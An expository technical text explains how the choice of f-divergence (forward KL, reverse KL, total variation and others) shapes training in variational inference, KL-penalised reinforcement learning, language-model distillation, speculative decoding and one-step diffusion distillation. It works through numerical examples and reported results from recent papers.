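A developer can minimise reverse KL if they can sample from the model q and compute both q(x) and p(x) at each sample. They need to know p(x) only up to a constant factor, and they need no samples from p. A teacher model provides both samples and probabilities, so the developer can compute any f-divergence exactly for each next-token prediction.

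### The mirror image of maximum likelihood

Suppose we can compute a positive function p̃(x) but not its total Z, so that p(x) = p̃(x)/Z. Then

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p̃(x)] + log Z.

Z is the same for every model, so we can ignore log Z when minimising, just as maximum likelihood ignores the entropy of the data. In the three-outcome example, suppose p̃ is 5, 4 and 1, so Z is 10. The average of log q − log p̃ over q is −1.789, and adding log 10 gives the true reverse KL, 0.514.

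The samples come from q, which changes with θ, so the gradient takes a different form from that of maximum likelihood:

∇θ KL(q‖p) = E_q[(log q(x) − log p̃(x) − b)·∇θ log q(x)].

Here b can be any number, because ∇θ log q(x) averages to zero under q, so b affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. With b = 0, the bracket is −0.693 at C, so drawing a C makes the model produce C more often, even though it already produces C too often. On average, the larger updates from draws of A and B outweigh this. If b is −1.789, the average of log q − log p̃ under q, the bracket at C is 1.095 and drawing a C lowers its score. With either b, the average gradient for the scores of A, B and C is (−0.302, −0.246, 0.548).

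Reverse KL is the only f-divergence whose gradient doesn't depend on Z. A wrong Z multiplies every density ratio t by the same factor. The gradient, Σ ∇θ q(x)·[f(t) − t·f′(t)], stays the same only if this adds a constant to the bracketed term, which happens only when that term is logarithmic in t. For forward KL and squared Hellinger, a wrong Z rescales the gradient without changing its direction. That would be harmless with a single target, but a language model has a separate target, with its own Z, for each prompt, so errors in Z give some prompts too much weight. For TV, even the direction depends on Z, because the gradient depends on whether p(x) is larger than q(x).

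### Variational inference

Statisticians often know a distribution only up to a constant factor. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. For a patient who tests positive, p̃ is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for "disease" and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for "no disease". Their sum, Z = 0.0585, is the overall probability of a positive test, and dividing by it gives a 15.4% chance of disease. With a thousand yes-or-no unknowns, Z would be a sum of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms.

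Variational inference avoids that sum by choosing a family of simple distributions and finding the q in it with the lowest average of log q − log p̃. For the patient, a q that gives each possibility 50% scores 3.165, and the correct probabilities score 2.839, which is −log Z. The difference of 0.326 is the reverse KL. The encoder of a variational autoencoder learns the same way.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

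Reinforcement learning of the kind used on language models usually maximises

J(q) = E_q[R(x)] − β·KL(q‖q₀),

for a reward R, an initial model q₀ and a penalty of strength β. Writing out the penalty and collecting terms gives

J(q) = E_q[R(x) − β log q(x) + β log q₀(x)]

= −β·E_q[log q(x) − log(q₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β))]

= −β·KL(q‖p) + β log Z, with p(x) = q₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z.

The last term doesn't depend on q, so maximising J is the same as minimising reverse KL to p. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies variational inference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats q₀ as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence. On this view the penalty is part of the target, since without it nothing would tie the answers to q₀.

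Suppose q₀ gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the reward is 1 for A and B, which are correct answers, and 0 for C. The target then depends on β:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |

As β shrinks, the target approaches q₀ with the wrong answers removed, but the incentive to keep both correct answers shrinks too. At β = 0.1, a model that always answers A scores 0.861, and one that splits evenly between A and B scores 0.931. At β = 0, both score 1. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that this weaker incentive explains why reinforcement learning makes language models more accurate but less varied.

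The developer also can't directly minimise reverse KL to the filtered target, which gives wrong answers probability zero. A softmax model always gives them some probability, so its reverse KL is infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that reverse KL is unusable as an objective for this target, while forward KL stays finite.

### Reaching the same target with forward KL

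Minimising forward KL requires samples from the target, which are easy to make when the reward is right-or-wrong. The developer generates many answers with q₀ and discards the wrong ones. The remaining answers are samples from the filtered target, as *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* explains, so the developer can train on them by maximum likelihood.

For a graded reward, the developer can keep every answer and weight its loss instead:

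E_p[−log q(x)] = E_q₀[w(x)·(−log q(x))], with w(x) = exp(R(x)/β)/Z.

Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the answers from q₀. With β = 0.5 in the example, Z is 4.195, so A and B each have weight 1.76 and C has weight 0.24. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes the same connection between penalised reinforcement learning and reward-weighted fine-tuning.

Both methods waste most of their samples when success is rare, for example when q₀ solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The developer can instead draw answers from the current model and weight each one by p(x)/q(x), so that more of the answers become useful as the model improves. Since the developer can now estimate the density ratio at every sample, they can minimise other f-divergences too. Kruszewski and colleagues used a family that runs from forward KL through squared Hellinger to reverse KL, and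 trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Settings near reverse KL gave the best chance of success on a single attempt, while settings near forward KL gave the best chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

### Training on saved conversations

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL to reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The paper trained models to correct themselves over several turns. The model attempts a maths problem, and if it is wrong it receives the message "Incorrect. Please think again." and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to generate new conversations after every update, because reverse KL is an average over the current model's outputs. Forward KL is an average over a fixed target distribution, so one set of conversations from the initial model can be used throughout training.

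For each problem, the method samples several conversations and gives each a return, which is higher for early success and lower for repeated answers. It then computes the weights above and fine-tunes the model on the last answer in each conversation. In theory, the method should train on all the answers, but the earlier answers in a successful conversation are all wrong, and training on only the last one gave higher accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems.

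Mu and colleagues justify swapping one KL for the other in two ways. If the model can match the target exactly, both KLs have the same minimum. If it can't, the two differ near the target by at most a constant times the cube of the total variation distance (TV). The second argument gives little support at the start of training, when the model can be far from the target. If the initial model solves a problem a third of the time, its TV from the filtered target is two thirds.

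The results are therefore better evidence than the theory. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three maths benchmarks and three general ones. All the training problems were mathematical.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, general | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 34.8 | 57.9 | 32.3 | 63.8 |
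| Plain fine-tuning, five turns | 46.7 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (UFO), five turns | 48.5 | 71.8 | 39.9 | 72.3 |
| DRIFT, five turns | 49.5 | 71.5 | 41.2 | 70.1 |

DRIFT did slightly better than reinforcement learning on maths and slightly worse on general questions. Some of the general questions are multiple choice, and Mu and colleagues found that UFO's models could guess by elimination because they rarely repeat an answer. DRIFT's training time grew only a little with the number of turns, while UFO's grew substantially.

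The best β was 0.1, which gives a correct first answer about 22,000 times the weight of a failure on the same problem, before any penalty for repetition, so in practice the method is close to filtering. But the weights average 1 for each problem, so if every sampled conversation fails, the model still trains on the wrong answers. The method also can't learn a strategy that the initial model never produces. Generating new conversations halfway through training helped modestly.

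### A teacher with visible probabilities

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. If the developer can see the teacher's next-token probabilities, then for any context they have both models' probabilities for every possible next token, perhaps a hundred thousand from each model. They can use these to compute forward KL, reverse KL, TV or any other f-divergence for that context exactly, with no sampling and no unknown constant.

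The developer still has to choose the contexts on which to compare the models, and these can come from text generated by the teacher or by the student. If the student makes an arithmetic error in its second line, the resulting context may never appear in the teacher's text.

For the KL divergences, the choice of text decides what the sum over tokens measures. The log-ratio of two string probabilities is a sum of next-token log-ratios, so

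KL(p‖q) over whole texts = E_p[Σ KL(pₜ‖qₜ)],

where pₜ and qₜ are the next-token distributions at position t. Forward KL over whole texts is therefore the sum of the token-level forward KLs on the teacher's text. Swapping the models shows that reverse KL over whole texts is the sum of the token-level reverse KLs on the student's text. Nothing stops a developer from using forward KL on the student's text, but the sum is then neither of the KLs over whole texts.

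When the student generates the text, θ also affects which contexts arise. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) explains that most implementations leave this effect out of the gradient. The resulting gradient estimate is biased but much less noisy.

### How the divergence sets the student's entropy

Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence from the effect of the text. They measured the student's entropy, which is how spread out its next-token probabilities are. They proved that, at a minimum of forward KL, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining forward KL.

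The proof uses the fact that a softmax model can make its predictions sharper or flatter by multiplying all its scores by a common factor. At a minimum of the loss, a tiny change in this factor doesn't affect the loss to first order. The average of log q over the teacher's tokens must therefore equal its average over the student's own tokens, which means the student's cross-entropy equals its entropy.

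Suppose a student can't tell two contexts apart. The teacher's next-token probabilities are (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) in one and (0.5, 0.01, 0.49) in the other, with an entropy of 0.742 in both. Minimising forward KL gives the student the average, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with an entropy of 1.040. The difference of 0.298 is the remaining forward KL. Minimising reverse KL gives about (0.78, 0.11, 0.11), with an entropy of 0.677, below the teacher's.

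But reverse KL doesn't always lower entropy. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in the other, both divergences lead the student to 0.5, which raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulations, reverse KL lowered entropy until the teacher became too hard to imitate, and then raised it.

The identity also applies to ordinary pre-training, where the data act as the teacher. The average entropy of a fully trained model's predictions should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 and Pythia language models with 70 million to 32 billion parameters and found close agreement. The loss therefore also measures how uncertain the model is on average.

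In the distillation experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to solve maths problems from teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each teacher, Zucchet and Linderman ran all four combinations of forward or reverse KL with the teacher's or the student's text, for a total of twelve runs of 800 steps. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. Using the student's text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times larger. So the low entropy of students trained on their own text comes mainly from the reverse KL that developers usually pair with it.

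All twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on the 500-problem maths test, compared with 42.9% before training. Each run used a single random seed, and Zucchet and Linderman didn't tune for accuracy, so these scores don't show which divergence is best for training students in maths.

The choice of divergence mattered more in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as a successful solution. This information makes the teacher more certain, the student learns to copy that certainty, and the next teacher is a copy of the more certain student. In tests on chemistry questions, reverse KL made entropy collapse, and so did updating the teacher at every step. Updating the teacher slowly prevented the collapse. Zucchet and Linderman note that one earlier paper on self-distillation reports using reverse KL, but its code uses forward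 KL.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time with the large model. Let p be the large model's next-token distribution and q the draft model's. The large model accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens where p is larger than q, in proportion to p − q.

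In the three-outcome example, the large model always accepts A and B but accepts C only 20% of the time. The acceptance rate is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is Σ min(p, q), or 1 − TV. In the other 40% of cases, the replacement is A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375. The final probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same as the large model's. A poor draft model therefore slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution.

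Developers usually train draft models with forward KL, although the acceptance rate depends on TV. The choice of divergence matters because draft models are far too small to match the large model. In *LK Losses*, Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026) fit one bell curve to a mixture of several. The overlap, which would be the acceptance rate, was 50.2% with forward KL, 50.8% with reverse KL and 60.2% with TV.

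However, training a new draft model on TV alone works badly. The gradient for each token's score is proportional to q, which an untrained model spreads over the whole vocabulary. If there are 100,000 tokens and the large model gives one of them a probability of 1, the TV gradient for that token's score is about −0.00001, compared with −1 for forward KL. Samarin and colleagues tried minimising the negative logarithm of the acceptance rate, which divides the TV gradient by the acceptance rate and makes it about −1 in this example. They also tried starting with mostly forward KL and shifting towards TV as acceptance improves.

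For a draft model paired with Llama 3.1 8B, the average number of tokens produced per round over three benchmarks was 3.86 with forward KL, 3.01 with TV, 3.99 with the logarithm and 4.01 with the mixture. Across six large models of up to 685 billion parameters, the mixture beat forward KL by 3.5% to 8.2%. TV also works with draft models that leave out rare tokens to save time. Leaving out a rare token makes forward KL infinite but only slightly lowers the acceptance rate.

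Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Entropy Bounds*, trained the drafting component of a Qwen3.5 model with five losses. The table shows the percentage of drafted tokens that the large model accepted:

| Loss | Maths | Code | Software engineering | Agent tasks | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.0 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 90.3 | 65.3 |
| Forward KL | 75.0 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
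| Reverse KL | 76.3 | 72.3 | 74.9 | 91.3 | 65.8 |
| TV | 77.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 66.7 |
| End-to-end TV | 78.0 | 74.6 | 83.1 | 97.0 | 67.6 |

Plain TV did well here, probably because the drafting component had already learned a reasonable distribution. The end-to-end version takes into account that one rejection discards every later token in the draft. If three drafted tokens each have an acceptance rate of 0.6, the expected number accepted is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.18. Raising the first rate to 0.7 increases this to 1.37, but raising the third increases it only to 1.21.

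Li and colleagues wanted faster drafting because generating text takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. With cross-entropy training, the number of accepted tokens fell steadily as the large model's entropy rose. With end-to-end TV training, it barely depended on entropy, and reinforcement learning ran up to 1.8 times faster than without drafting.

TV loses most of its advantage when the large model always writes its most likely token. The large model then accepts a draft token only if it matches its own, so the overlap between the distributions matters much less. In this setting, Samarin and colleagues' mixture beat forward KL by only 0.5% to 1.8%. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, therefore derive a separate loss for this setting from the probability that the draft model gives to the large model's top choice at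 each position. They found that this loss suits top-choice decoding better, while a TV loss over the whole draft gives substantial gains when the large model samples its tokens.

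## Why do one-step image generators use reverse KL?

Reverse KL is the only f-divergence that a developer can minimise using just the scores of the two distributions, and diffusion models provide scores. Diffusion models make good images but run a large network many times for each one. In *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025) report that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 2.59 seconds per image with 100 runs. A student model trained to imitate it takes 0.09 seconds with one run.

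The student is a generator G that turns random numbers z into an image x = G(z). As with a GAN, the developer can sample from it but can't compute its density q(x). This rules out maximum likelihood, which is how forward KL is minimised when a language model is trained on a text corpus. Computing the diffusion teacher's density p(x) is slow, but the teacher gives the score of any noisy image in one run.

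### The gradient through a generator

Every f-divergence has the gradient Σ ∇θ q(x)·g(x), where g(x) = f(t) − t·f′(t) and t = p(x)/q(x). With a generator, changing θ moves each image, so the sum equals the average rate at which g changes as the images move, with the function g held fixed:

Σ ∇θ q(x)·g(x) = E_z[∇x g(x)·∇θ G(z)].

The derivative of f(t) − t·f′(t) with respect to t is −t·f″(t), and ∇x t equals t·∇x log t. So ∇x g = −t²·f″(t)·∇x log t. Since log t = log p − log q, this gives the main theorem of Xu and colleagues:

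∇θ D_f(p‖q) = −E_z[h(t)·(∇x log p(x) − ∇x log q(x))·∇θ G(z)], with h(t) = t²·f″(t).

Gradient descent moves each image along the teacher's score minus the student's score. As with GANs, the divergence affects only the size of the step, here through the weight h:

| Divergence | f″(t) | h(t) | h at t = 0.1 | h at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1/t² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 1/t | t | 0.1 | 10 |
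| χ²(p‖q) | 2 | 2t² | 0.02 | 200 |
| χ²(q‖p) | 2/t³ | 2/t | 20 | 0.2 |
| Squared Hellinger, H² | ½·t^(−3/2) | ½√t | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | 1/(t(t + 1)) | t/(t + 1) | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Only reverse KL has a constant weight h(t), so its gradient can be computed from scores without knowing the density ratio t. Scores alone can't determine t because they give the slope of log p at a point but not its value. If h(t) = c, then f″(t) = c/t², so f is −c·log t plus a multiple of t − 1. The second term averages to zero, leaving a multiple of reverse KL. With plain data samples instead of scores, only forward KL avoids the density ratio.

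Xu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any continuous, non-negative h gives the gradient of some f-divergence, so a developer could choose the weight first. *One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* (2025) derives a similar formula from Bregman divergences, also with a weight that depends on the density ratio.

The weight in the forward KL gradient can make single-sample estimates very noisy, even in one dimension. Suppose the teacher's distribution is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the student produces x = z + θ, where z follows the same distribution and θ = 2. The teacher's score is −x and the student's is −(x − 2), so the difference is −2 everywhere. Forward and reverse KL are both 2, and so are their gradients with respect to θ. With reverse KL, every sample gives a gradient of exactly 2. With forward KL, each sample is weighted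 by the ratio of teacher to student density, which is 0.14 at x = 2 and 7.4 at x = 0, so the single-sample estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 14.6.

Total variation (TV) falls outside the theorem, which requires f to be twice continuously differentiable. For TV, f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which is two straight lines meeting in a corner at t = 1, so f″ is zero everywhere else and doesn't exist there. The formula would give a gradient of zero for any student. In the example, though, TV is 0.683 and changes at a rate of 0.242 with respect to θ. All of this change comes from samples crossing x = 1, where p and q are equal, and the rate equals the student's density at that point.

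### Distribution matching distillation

Diff-Instruct introduced this use of reverse KL in 2023, and Tianwei Yin and colleagues developed it into distribution matching distillation (DMD) in 2024. The teacher's scores describe noisy images, so both methods add the same amount of noise to the student's images and compare the two noisy distributions at many noise levels. The noise also makes the distributions overlap. If the noisy distributions match exactly, so do the original ones.

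The student's score is unknown, so a second diffusion model has to learn it. Xu and colleagues' method, f-distill, adds a classifier to supply t. Training starts with a student copied from the teacher and then repeats these steps:

1. Generate a batch of images with the student and add noise at random levels.
2. Run the noisy images through the teacher and the auxiliary score network, and subtract the second score from the first.
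3. Estimate t at each image from the classifier's odds that the image is real, and compute h(t).
4. Multiply the score difference by h(t) and pass the result back through the generator to update θ. Add a small GAN loss from the same classifier.
5. For the next few iterations, leave the student alone. Train the auxiliary network to remove noise from the student's images (denoising score matching), and train the classifier on real and generated images.

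Training updates the student in one iteration out of five on small images and one out of ten with Stable Diffusion. For reverse KL, the developer can skip step 3. The other divergences depend on a ratio that is only approximate, because the classifier compares the student with real images rather than with the teacher's distribution p. Xu and colleagues found the ratio inaccurate early in text-to-image training, so they started from a student already trained with reverse KL.

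Large weights make training unstable, and a useful measure of the problem is the variance of h after dividing h by its average. In the bell-curve example, this variance is 0 for reverse KL, 1.7 for squared Hellinger, 54 for forward KL and about 9 million for χ²(p‖q). Xu and colleagues reduce it in two stages. They first group the images by noise level and divide each ratio t by its group's average, since t averages 1 under the student. They then divide h by its average over the batch. This keeps the relative weights within a batch, but step sizes no longer match the divergence's true gradient.

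### Which divergence gives the best images?

The table shows Fréchet inception distances, where lower is better. The MS-COCO column is for text-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the teacher.

| Training objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 without GAN loss | ImageNet, 64 pixels | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.13 | 4.07 | 1.27 | 8.17 |
| Forward KL | 1.92 | 3.76 | 1.21 | 8.70 |
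| Jensen–Shannon | 2.00 | 3.98 | 1.16 | 7.42 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.99 | 3.81 | – | – |
| GAN loss alone | 2.60 | – | 1.88 | – |

No divergence is best on every data set. Forward KL is best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, but worst on MS-COCO, where its training loss also fluctuated far more than that of Jensen–Shannon. Xu and colleagues suspect that the inaccurate ratio is the cause. Jensen–Shannon, whose weight never exceeds 1, is best on the two harder data sets. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues also tried Jeffreys, the sum of the two KLs, which scored 2.05, and a softened reverse KL with weight 1/(t + 1), which scored 2.21.

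The GAN loss matters more than the divergence. Removing it roughly doubles the distance on CIFAR-10, while the distances for the best and worst divergences in that column differ by only 0.31. The GAN loss also explains how a one-step student can beat its teacher, which reaches a distance of 2.35 on ImageNet with 79 runs per image. It lets the student learn from real images, which contain information about how to improve on the teacher that the teacher's scores lack.

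### What guidance changes

Text-to-image developers rarely use the teacher's plain score. They use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The guided score is the score without the prompt plus α times the difference the prompt makes, with α above 1. The DMD update then splits into the ordinary score difference from the theorem and (α − 1) times the prompt's effect on the teacher's score. The second part doesn't involve the student's distribution.

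*Decoupled DMD* (2025) tested the parts separately. Training with the guidance part alone quickly produced a good few-step generator, but the images became oversaturated and noisy and training eventually collapsed. The score difference alone gave much worse images. Together they trained stably. Replacing the score difference with a simple constraint on the mean and variance of each image's values also prevented the collapse, though the images were worse. In this setting, reverse KL mostly keeps training stable while guidance does most of the work. (The paper prints the KL in the forward order, but its gradient is that of reverse KL.)

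This also limits what the MS-COCO results show. Xu and colleagues used a guidance strength of 1.75 there, so none of the students in that column followed the exact gradient of an f-divergence.

### Keeping up with the student

Reverse KL can be minimised without the density ratio, but this requires an auxiliary network to track a student that keeps changing. *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the sizes of the teacher and auxiliary networks on 256-pixel ImageNet images, keeping the student at 33 million parameters. With an auxiliary network the same size as the student, a medium-sized teacher gave a distance of 28.5, the next two larger teachers gave 34.9 and 40.2, and training collapsed with a teacher of 951 million parameters. Enlarging the teacher and the auxiliary network together improved the student at every size, lowering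 the distance from 34.0 to 21.4. In every run that collapsed, the auxiliary network was smaller than the teacher. This matters in practice because several video projects pair a teacher of 14 billion parameters with an auxiliary network of 1.3 billion.

A classifier can replace the auxiliary network. The best classifier's log-odds equal log t, so their gradient with respect to the image is the score difference. *DMAD* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) trains the student to raise the average log-odds of its noisy images, which follows the reverse KL gradient when the classifier is perfect. This is a GAN with noise and a particular loss. The teacher only has to provide sample images, which the developer can generate once and store. A second output of the classifier compares the student's images with real ones.

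On two nearby mixtures of bell curves, where the true gradient is known, the classifier's gradient error was 0.144 and DMD's was 1.539. DMD subtracts two separately learned scores, so when the distributions are close, small errors in each can exceed the difference between them. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, DMAD scored 1.24, or 1.04 with a classifier built on pretrained image features (lower is better). Yu and colleagues list the reverse-KL method DMD2 at 1.51, and at 1.28 after longer training. That improvement of 0.23 is about twice the gap between reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon in f-distill.

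### Fisher divergences and video

The Fisher divergence, the average squared score difference used in score matching, isn't an f-divergence, but it doesn't need the density ratio. *Uni-Instruct* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) connects the two families. Adding the same noise to two distributions makes them more alike, and the f-divergence between them shrinks at a rate of half the average of h(t) times the squared score difference, per unit of noise variance. Adding up these decreases over all noise levels gives the original divergence. For reverse KL, h is 1, so the divergence is half the sum of the Fisher divergences. In the bell-curve example, noise of variance s reduces the score difference from 2 to 2/(1 + s). Adding up half its square over all s gives 2, which is the reverse KL. A training method based on this result reached an FID of 1.02 on 64-pixel ImageNet images in one step.

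Interest in Fisher-type objectives has grown in video, where reverse KL tends to produce students with too little movement. Reverse KL is an average over the student's own outputs, so, as *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) notes, the student tends to produce mostly the teacher's most common kinds of output. In *SGMD*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained four-step students of a 14-billion-parameter video model. Fréchet video distance, the video version of the image measure, is computed here against the teacher's videos, and the amount of motion is the average movement between frames.

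| Method | Amount of motion | Fréchet video distance | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 steps | 9.41 | 0 | 86.67 |
| DMD2 (reverse KL) | 4.51 | 115.1 | 85.05 |
| Plain Fisher objective | 8.18 | 126.7 | 82.98 |
| SGMD | 9.29 | 100.3 | 84.77 |

SGMD adds terms to the Fisher objective that keep the student and the auxiliary network close together. It then needs only one auxiliary update per student update, where DMD2 needs five, and each round of training is about three times faster. Human judges preferred SGMD's videos overall in 65% of comparisons and DMD2's in 13%, and called the rest ties.

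The extra motion may depend on how SGMD handles errors in the student's estimated score, rather than on the divergence itself. *SGMD* proves that, with exact scores, its version of the Fisher objective moves the student in the same direction as reverse KL. Another Fisher-type method in the same test produced even less motion than DMD2, at 3.27.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also need many network runs, and text adds a difficulty because a sampled token can't move gradually in the direction of a score. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Le Van Kiem, Simsekli and colleagues, 2026) minimises reverse KL in two ways. At each position, the student outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

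Simplex-DMD treats these probabilities as a blended token. It averages the tokens' numerical representations in those proportions and adds noise, so the score difference can be backpropagated to the student as it is for images. Reinforce-DMD samples actual tokens. Its gradient multiplies ∇θ log q by the log-ratio of the noisy distributions, so here even reverse KL needs the value of log t as well as its slope. Scores don't provide that value, so the method trains a classifier to estimate it.

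Le Van Kiem and colleagues measured the perplexity of 1,024-token texts under GPT-2 Large, an older language model. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so they compared methods at equal entropy of word frequencies. With four network runs, Simplex-DMD scored 45.6, the best earlier distillation method 90.2 and the undistilled teacher 317. With 256 runs, Simplex-DMD's text became too repetitive to compare, while Reinforce-DMD scored 14.9 and the best earlier method 18.6. Without a KL penalty for straying from the teacher's token probabilities, the entropy of Reinforce-DMD's output fell almost to zero.

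## How does the choice of divergence change the trained model?

If the model q can match the data distribution p exactly, every f-divergence is minimised by q = p. Otherwise, the divergences differ in which errors they penalise most.

Training can also fail to match the target even when the model is able to match it exactly. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies a target with two peaks, or modes, and a model of the same form, trained by following the gradient of reverse KL. For some settings, the model always collapses onto one peak. Annealing can prevent this by starting training at a high temperature, which flattens the target so that the model spreads out, and then gradually lowering the temperature.

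### One bell curve and two peaks

Suppose half of the data come from a normal distribution with mean −2.5 and half from one with mean 2.5, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a single normal distribution, so it can't fit both peaks.

Suppose the data come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −2.5 and 2.5, each with variance 1. The log loss of a single normal model depends on the data only through their mean and variance, so the model with the lowest forward KL matches both. It has mean 0 and variance 1 + 2.5² = 7.25. About 29% of its outputs fall between −1 and 1, compared with only 7% of the data.

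Reverse KL is harder to minimise because it has several local minima. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes one minimum at each peak when the peaks are far enough apart. At ±2.5 there is also a minimum between the peaks:

| Bell curve | Mean | Standard deviation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forward KL | 0 | 2.69 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
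| Reverse KL minimum near a peak | ±2.38 | 1.14 | 3.9 | 0.67 |
| Reverse KL minimum between the peaks | 0 | 2.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

A model that starts near one peak stays there. Its reverse KL is about log 2, or 0.69, because the data put only half their probability on that peak, so the model's density there is about twice that of the data. But the wide curve has a lower reverse KL because the valley between the peaks is fairly shallow, with the data density at 0 still about 9% of its height at the peaks.

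If we move the peaks to ±4, the valley is almost empty. The best curve between the peaks now has a reverse KL of 1.87, and a curve on one peak still has 0.69, so covering one peak is clearly better. Forward KL is instead much lower for the wide curve (0.72) than for a curve on one peak (15.3).

Forward KL averages over the data, so it heavily penalises a model that gives real data very little probability. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, so it heavily penalises outputs that almost never occur in the data. A model that leaves out half the data can have a reverse KL of only log 2. Researchers therefore call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

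### Which peaks survive

When the data distribution has several separate peaks of different sizes, reverse KL favours the largest. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *CoDMD* for a target made of non-overlapping components, with weights π₁, π₂ and so on, and a model that must copy exactly one of them. If the model copies component j, the data density p(x) is π_j times the model's density at every output, so the log-ratio of model to data, and therefore the reverse KL, is −log π_j. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, copying each component gives a reverse KL of 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 respectively.

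If the model covers only component j, even imperfectly, its reverse KL is the KL from the model to that component, minus log π_j, where π_j is the component's weight. Fitting a component of weight 0.4 perfectly gives a reverse KL of 0.92, which is lower than the 1.01 from fitting a component of weight 0.6 with a KL of 0.5. Neither value depends on the other components. The forward KL is infinite in both cases.

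Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use the proof to explain why few-step video generators trained with reverse KL lose variety, but their measurements only partly support this explanation. On a standard score for the amount of motion, a 14-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL scored below its teacher (64.4 against 68.6), but a 1.3-billion-parameter student scored above its teacher (71.1 against 67.2). Real students can cover more than one kind of output, so the proof describes an extreme case.

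The form of the model can also force a collapse. In the earlier example of two towns where it always rains in exactly one, suppose the model must forecast the towns independently. Minimising forward KL gives each town a 50% chance of rain, so half of the forecasts are impossible. Any such model that produces both real cases also produces impossible ones, which makes its reverse KL infinite. Reverse KL is therefore finite only for models that always put the rain in the same town. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025) proves a version of this for models whose coordinates are independent and targets with any number of well-separated components.

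Minimising forward KL fits a model only to what is in the training data. If a developer fine-tunes a model on code alone, forward KL is lowest when the model gives poetry no probability, because that probability could go to code instead. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for mixtures of bell curves, where training on some of the peaks removes the others completely at the optimum. Under reverse KL, if the peaks barely overlap, a part of the model that already matches one peak is hardly drawn towards the others.

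### Bad data

Covering all the data is a drawback when some of them are errors. Suppose 1% of the data are garbage, and a good model gives this garbage a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰ while fitting the rest perfectly. Its forward KL is

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻¹⁰) + 0.99·log(0.99) = 0.184 − 0.010 = 0.174.

Almost all of this comes from the garbage data. The table also shows the weight on ∇θ log q(x) at a garbage data point, where the density ratio t is 10⁸. A more negative weight pulls the model harder towards the garbage data.

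| Divergence | Value | Weight at a garbage point |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.174 | −1 |
| χ²(p‖q) | 1,000,000 | −100,000,000 |
| Squared Hellinger, H² | 0.010 | −0.0001 |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | −0.0000002 |
| Total variation, TV | 0.010 | 0 |

Under TV, H² and reverse KL, the model is about 0.01 away from the data, which is roughly the fraction of data that are wrong. Chi-squared, χ²(p‖q), is far more sensitive than forward KL because it squares the ratio p/q.

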